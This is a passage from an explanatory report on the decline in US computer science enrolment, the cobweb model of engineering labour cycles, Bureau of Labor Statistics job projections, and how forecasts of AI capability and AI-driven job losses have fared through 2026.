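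WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports that the number of international graduate students had grown by about 50% in several years before federal policies disrupted student visas and cancelled research funding. Visas also affect the degree's value to foreign students, who generally need an H-1B work visa to stay after graduating. The Trump administration wants to raise the fee for that visa above $100,000, and Northwestern's computer science chair told Hollingsworth and Forster that many of the small companies now hiring have no experience with these visas.

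Visas are probably only part of the explanation. Graduate computing programmes lost about 31,000 students in autumn 2025, while the number of international graduate students in all subjects fell by only 10,000. If other subjects didn't gain international students and colleges recorded nationality accurately, international students accounted for at most a third of the computing loss. Neither condition is certain, so the share could be higher.

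New limits on federal loans to graduate students took effect in 2026. They may have contributed to the 10.4% fall that autumn, but they came too late to explain the larger fall the year before.

### The falls after 1986 and 2004

Computer science has gone through two long slumps in the US before. Bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences fell 42%, from about 42,000 in 1986 to about 24,500 in 1994, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. After the dotcom crash, they fell 36%, from about 59,500 in 2004 to 38,000 in 2009.

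The second peak in degrees came three to four years after technology shares began to collapse in 2000, because students who had enrolled during the boom were still graduating. For the same reason, the current record number of degrees is a poor measure of how many students want to study computing today.

After the two earlier slumps, degrees took about fifteen years to regain their 1986 level and eleven to regain their 2004 level. Enrolment has now fallen by about a fifth in two years, which isn't directly comparable with a fall in degrees. If the number of graduates eventually drops by the same proportion, this slump will be about half as deep as the earlier ones. But it may deepen, since preliminary figures for 2026 show enrolment falling faster than in 2025.

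In the 1980s many departments also limited admissions because they couldn't hire enough teachers, so some of that fall was not the students' choice. A shortage of places is an unlikely cause this time, at least at Northwestern. Its computer science department doubled its staff to meet demand and now teaches more students from other subjects.

### The cobweb model

The standard economic explanation for these swings is the cobweb model, named for the shape it traces on a graph of supply and demand. When engineers are scarce, salaries rise and more students enrol. They graduate together about four years later, and salaries fall. Fewer students then enrol, which creates the next shortage. Richard Freeman applied the model to the US market for engineers between 1948 and 1972 in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976).

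The model assumes that training takes years and that students expect today's market to last. Suppose that every extra 1% of graduates lowers starting pay by 0.5%, and that every 1% cut in pay lowers enrolment by 1.6%. If the market starts with 10% too many graduates, it develops as follows, with each figure measured against its long-run level:

| Year | Graduates | Starting pay | New students |
|---|---|---|---|
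| 0 | +10% | −5% | −8% |
| 4 | −8% | +4% | +6.4% |
| 8 | +6.4% | −3.2% | −5.1% |
| 12 | −5.1% | +2.6% | +4.1% |

Each swing is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 times as large as the one before. If students reacted strongly enough to push this product above 1, the swings would grow.

*Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), a Virginia Tech thesis, extended Freeman's model to 1986 and found that it tracked engineering enrolment closely. Research spending and engineers' starting salaries relative to those of other graduates were important influences on enrolment. This supports the claim that students respond to the job market, but it is weaker evidence that they ignore the future, since current pay may be a sensible guide to later pay.

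Students who entered in 2021 fit the pattern well. They chose computer science as software job adverts climbed towards their early-2022 peak, and graduated in a record-sized class in 2025, when adverts were about a third below their pre-pandemic level. Students who entered in 2025 chose the subject in that weak market and will graduate in 2029. Their class is about 13% smaller at the departments in the Taulbee Survey, and will shrink further if more of them switch to other subjects. The classes of 2026 to 2028 enrolled before the fall in new students, so the supply of graduates may stay high for a few more years.

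If the cobweb model holds, the class of 2029 should find jobs more easily. Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, has warned employers that they will be short of mid-level staff in a few years if they don't hire beginners now.

That prediction could fail if demand for beginners keeps falling. For example, if 120 graduates competed for 100 entry-level jobs in 2025, 20 would miss out. A class 13% smaller would have 104 graduates in 2029. If the number of jobs recovered to 115, employers would be short of 11 people. If AI instead cut it to 80, then 24 graduates would miss out, more than in 2025 despite the smaller class. In the earlier slumps, demand for programmers eventually recovered and drew students back. The cobweb model assumes such a recovery, so it can't predict whether AI will prevent one.

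Supply could also adjust faster than it used to. Cycles are shorter when people can enter an occupation without lengthy training, according to an appendix to a National Academies report. If AI tools let engineers and data scientists do more software work, employers could fill a shortage without waiting for new computer science graduates. They could also hire people who graduated between 2023 and 2028 and never found a software job, if those graduates had kept their skills up to date.

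Immigration has also made cycles faster and changes in pay smaller. Since the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, employers have been able to bring in more engineers within about a year. Higher visa fees and fewer international graduate students would make this harder, so a shortage around 2029 could be worse than past cobweb cycles suggest.

Finally, students may look further ahead than the model assumes. A first job is a small part of a career, and *College Majors and Earnings Growth*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the earnings of computer science and engineering graduates have grown at least as fast as those of most other graduates. A student who expected this to continue might enrol in a bad year because others were staying away. But those graduates' careers mostly took place before AI could write software, so students entering now cannot judge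 their prospects from the experience of an earlier class.

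## Forecasts of software and white-collar jobs, and how earlier ones fared

Students who start computer science in 2026 will graduate around 2030, so they need some idea of what the job market will look like then. The official US source is a set of ten-year projections that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) updates every year. In the latest edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), total employment grows 3.5% between 2025 and 2035. BLS projects growth of 10% for software developers and, in its figures for programmers, a fall of 7%. The office occupations below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*:

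| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 | +10.2% |
| Computer programmers | 110,800 | 102,700 | −7.3% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | 2,524,100 | −5.3% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | 1,446,800 | −5.6% |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | 98,200 | −25.5% |

BLS projects that office and administrative support as a whole will lose 752,100 jobs, more than any other major group. AI is only one reason. According to TechInformed, BLS also attributes the fall in data entry jobs to older technology such as optical character recognition. Web developers are in the same top exposure category as customer service representatives, yet BLS projects that the number of web developers will grow by almost 4%.

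Job seekers depend more on turnover than on growth. BLS projects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers combined, and only about 18,500 of those come from growth. The rest replace people who retire or change occupation. If employers left a fifth of those vacated jobs unfilled, the number of jobs would almost stop growing.

### How the projections treat AI

BLS first projects the labour force, the economy's output and employment in each industry. It then estimates what share of each industry's jobs an occupation will hold:

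jobs in an occupation = sum over industries (industry's employment × occupation's share of it)

Suppose insurers employ 100,000 people, 6% of them developers, and BLS expects the industry to grow 5%. If analysts think insurers will need relatively more software and raise the projected share to 6.6%, the number of developers grows from 6,000 to 6,930, or 15.5%. If they think AI will let fewer developers do the work and cut the projected share to 5.4%, the number falls to 5,670, or 5.5%.

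AI affects the projections mostly through this judgement about shares. In the 2024–34 edition, BLS lowered the share for programmers because of automation. For developers, it listed only reasons to raise the share, such as internet-connected devices and AI research, and made no reduction for higher productivity. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, acknowledged that productivity gains could outweigh the demand for software, but saw "no clear evidence" that they would. The projected growth in developer jobs therefore depends on the disputed assumption that demand for software is elastic.

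The projections also can't show mass unemployment, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumes full employment in the final year. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, projected output would be higher and every job count would stay the same. BLS says in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* that the figures are "not intended to be a forecast". They describe what would happen if, among other things, technology advanced at its historical pace. If it advances much faster, BLS says its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". So the projected 10% growth is poor evidence that AI won't displace developers.

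BLS has already become less optimistic about them. The table combines the latest figures with those from BLS's 2023–33 edition, O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* and BLS's earlier profile of programmers:

| Edition | Software developers | Computer programmers | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | +17.9% | −9.6% | +4.0% |
| 2024–34 | +16% | −6% | +3% |
| 2025–35 | +10% | −7% | +3.5% |

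The projection for all jobs went up slightly, so a gloomier view of the whole economy can't explain the latest cut for developers. Slow recent growth probably explains some of it, since developer jobs rose by only 1.5% between 2023 and 2025 in these data, less than half the pace needed to reach the 17.9%. The new projection is about 1% a year, the same as the growth Crane and Soto found for coders since ChatGPT's release.

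Machovec and colleagues give two examples of how BLS has handled new technology. In the early 2000s, it projected that digital cameras would cut the number of photo-processing workers by 23.6% in ten years, but the number fell by 67%. In the 2010s, it made no adjustment for self-driving trucks, and the number of truck drivers kept growing. BLS chose both examples itself, so they don't show how accurate its projections usually are, but the first shows that it can correctly predict the direction of a change and still greatly underestimate its size.

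### Executives and their critics

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known warning about office jobs. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. US unemployment was 4.3% in March 2026, and in June employment of 22–25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 11% below its late-2022 level. The first of those dates has passed without anything close to the losses he described, but the last is more than three years away.

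Two months before that, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and "essentially all of the code" within twelve. In April 2026, a month after the twelve-month deadline, Snap, which was keen to advertise its use of AI, said that AI was writing 65% of its new code. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year.

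*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists Altman's prediction and Amodei's 90% as missed. That is a little harsh on Altman, who seems to have been early by perhaps a year. Few developers used agents every day in 2025, but a large minority did in 2026. Neither man's prediction about coding implies a particular number of engineers, since an engineer who no longer types code may still have plenty of other work.

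Both executives sell AI, and their companies are worth more if investors believe it can do the work of junior staff. That is a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake. Amodei presented his jobs forecast as a warning, which could also invite regulation, so his commercial interest doesn't show that he was insincere.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in June 2026 that the evidence is already enough to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches some threshold of ability. They add that software has few regulatory barriers, so most other professions should be better protected. They are cautiously optimistic about demand for software engineering, though they expect that some engineers' careers may be unstable even if total demand is healthy. Bessen wrote in March that mass unemployment of developers "seems unlikely to happen soon". None of the three sells AI, but Narayanan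 and Kapoor have built a newsletter around the view that AI is a "normal technology", and their reputations would suffer if that proved wrong. All three set no deadlines, which makes their forecasts harder to prove wrong than Amodei's.

### The estimate that 47% of jobs were at risk

The most famous earlier estimate is from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine-learning experts first labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model of how those labels related to traits such as originality, manual dexterity and persuasion to give each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. The 47% is the share of employment in occupations with a probability above 70%. Their timescale was "perhaps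 a decade or two", or roughly 2023 to 2033.

Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could technically do and did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear, but many people who quoted their 47% figure treated it as a prediction of unemployment. As a forecast of job losses, it looks badly wrong so far. US employment grew 10.9% between 2015 and 2025. Frey and Osborne gave heavy truck drivers a 79% probability of automation, but the number of drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

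"The Future of Employment" (2013) is more fairly judged by whether it ranked the right occupations as vulnerable, and for generative AI it often did not. It gave writers and application developers only about a 4% probability of automation, partly because it treated originality as hard to automate. Freelance writers were among the first to lose work to ChatGPT, and software work is now near the top of most exposure rankings. The paper gave accountants a 94% probability, yet there is still little evidence that they have lost jobs.

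### Too low on ability, too high on job losses

Recent forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with results:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | 23% (Todd, who was well above the average forecaster) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
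| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests correcting for this by assuming that what they promise within six months will tend to arrive in six to 18. Judged this way, they look much better than in a tally of hits and misses, which counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss.

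Todd has argued since early 2025 that there is a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so fast progress suits his case. But the gaps in the table are too large to be a matter of interpretation.

Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment by now, though they often underestimated AI's abilities. The forecasts of job loss that look too high came mainly from people who assumed that employers would stop needing workers soon after AI could do their tasks.

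This hasn't happened partly because AI still assists with only a small part of all work. Most forecasters expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Even if AI had done half the work on those tasks, it would have replaced less than 3% of all labour.

Benchmarks also mostly contain tasks with answers a computer can check. AI companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder for tasks such as choosing a research direction. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An engineer's job includes both kinds of task, so a score on the checkable ones overstates how much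 of the job AI can take over.

### Is the record so far a guide?

METR measures progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days). They rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026. Progress used to be slower. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025 and 210 days historically.

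People who expect large job losses can reasonably object that most employment studies cover a much weaker technology. The natural experiment with GitHub Copilot, for example, ended in June 2025. The effect of an assistant that saves an engineer an hour is a poor guide to how many engineers a company will want when an agent can do a year's work. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI will complete software tasks that take a person a working month by about September 2027, and a working year by autumn 2028. If it doubles every 210 days, as it did earlier, AI will reach a working year around mid-2030.

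These dates are rough, and a 50% success rate isn't good enough to leave an agent unsupervised. The measurements are also noisy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January 2026 she expected a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this much too conservative, because a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, more than double the previous best. But that estimate's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The 27 hours measured in November is close to her original forecast, although METR had added harder tasks by then, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

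Those who expect slower displacement argue that employers and customers adjust much more slowly than AI models improve. The Bureau of Labor Statistics argues that companies need time to work out how to use a new technology, and that displacement has usually taken longer than technologists expected. Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies have good reasons to keep experienced staff, who have the tacit knowledge needed to use AI well. Layoffs also involve severance pay, hurt morale and can force a company to rehire.

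Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence counts against mass layoffs at the levels of ability AI had reached by mid-2026, but it can't rule them out at a higher level. Still, ability alone doesn't predict employment. The time horizon grew more than twentyfold in 20 months, while employment in computer systems design fell by about 1% in the year to October 2026.

The two sides expect clearly different outcomes by 2030. The fastest timetable comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI fully automates coding in 2027 and surpasses people at everything else later that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, both milestones would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to 75%, but expect growth in computing power and research staff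 to slow. The BLS projection, by contrast, implies that the United States will have about 1.8 million software developers in 2030, some 5% more than in 2025.

Amodei's forecast could partly come true even if that total is right, because a cut in hiring reduces entry-level jobs much faster than total headcount. If people spend three years at entry level, halving the intake halves the number of entry-level jobs within three years. Unemployment of 10–20% by 2030 is much harder to reach through slower hiring alone, and would probably require employers to lay off many experienced staff.
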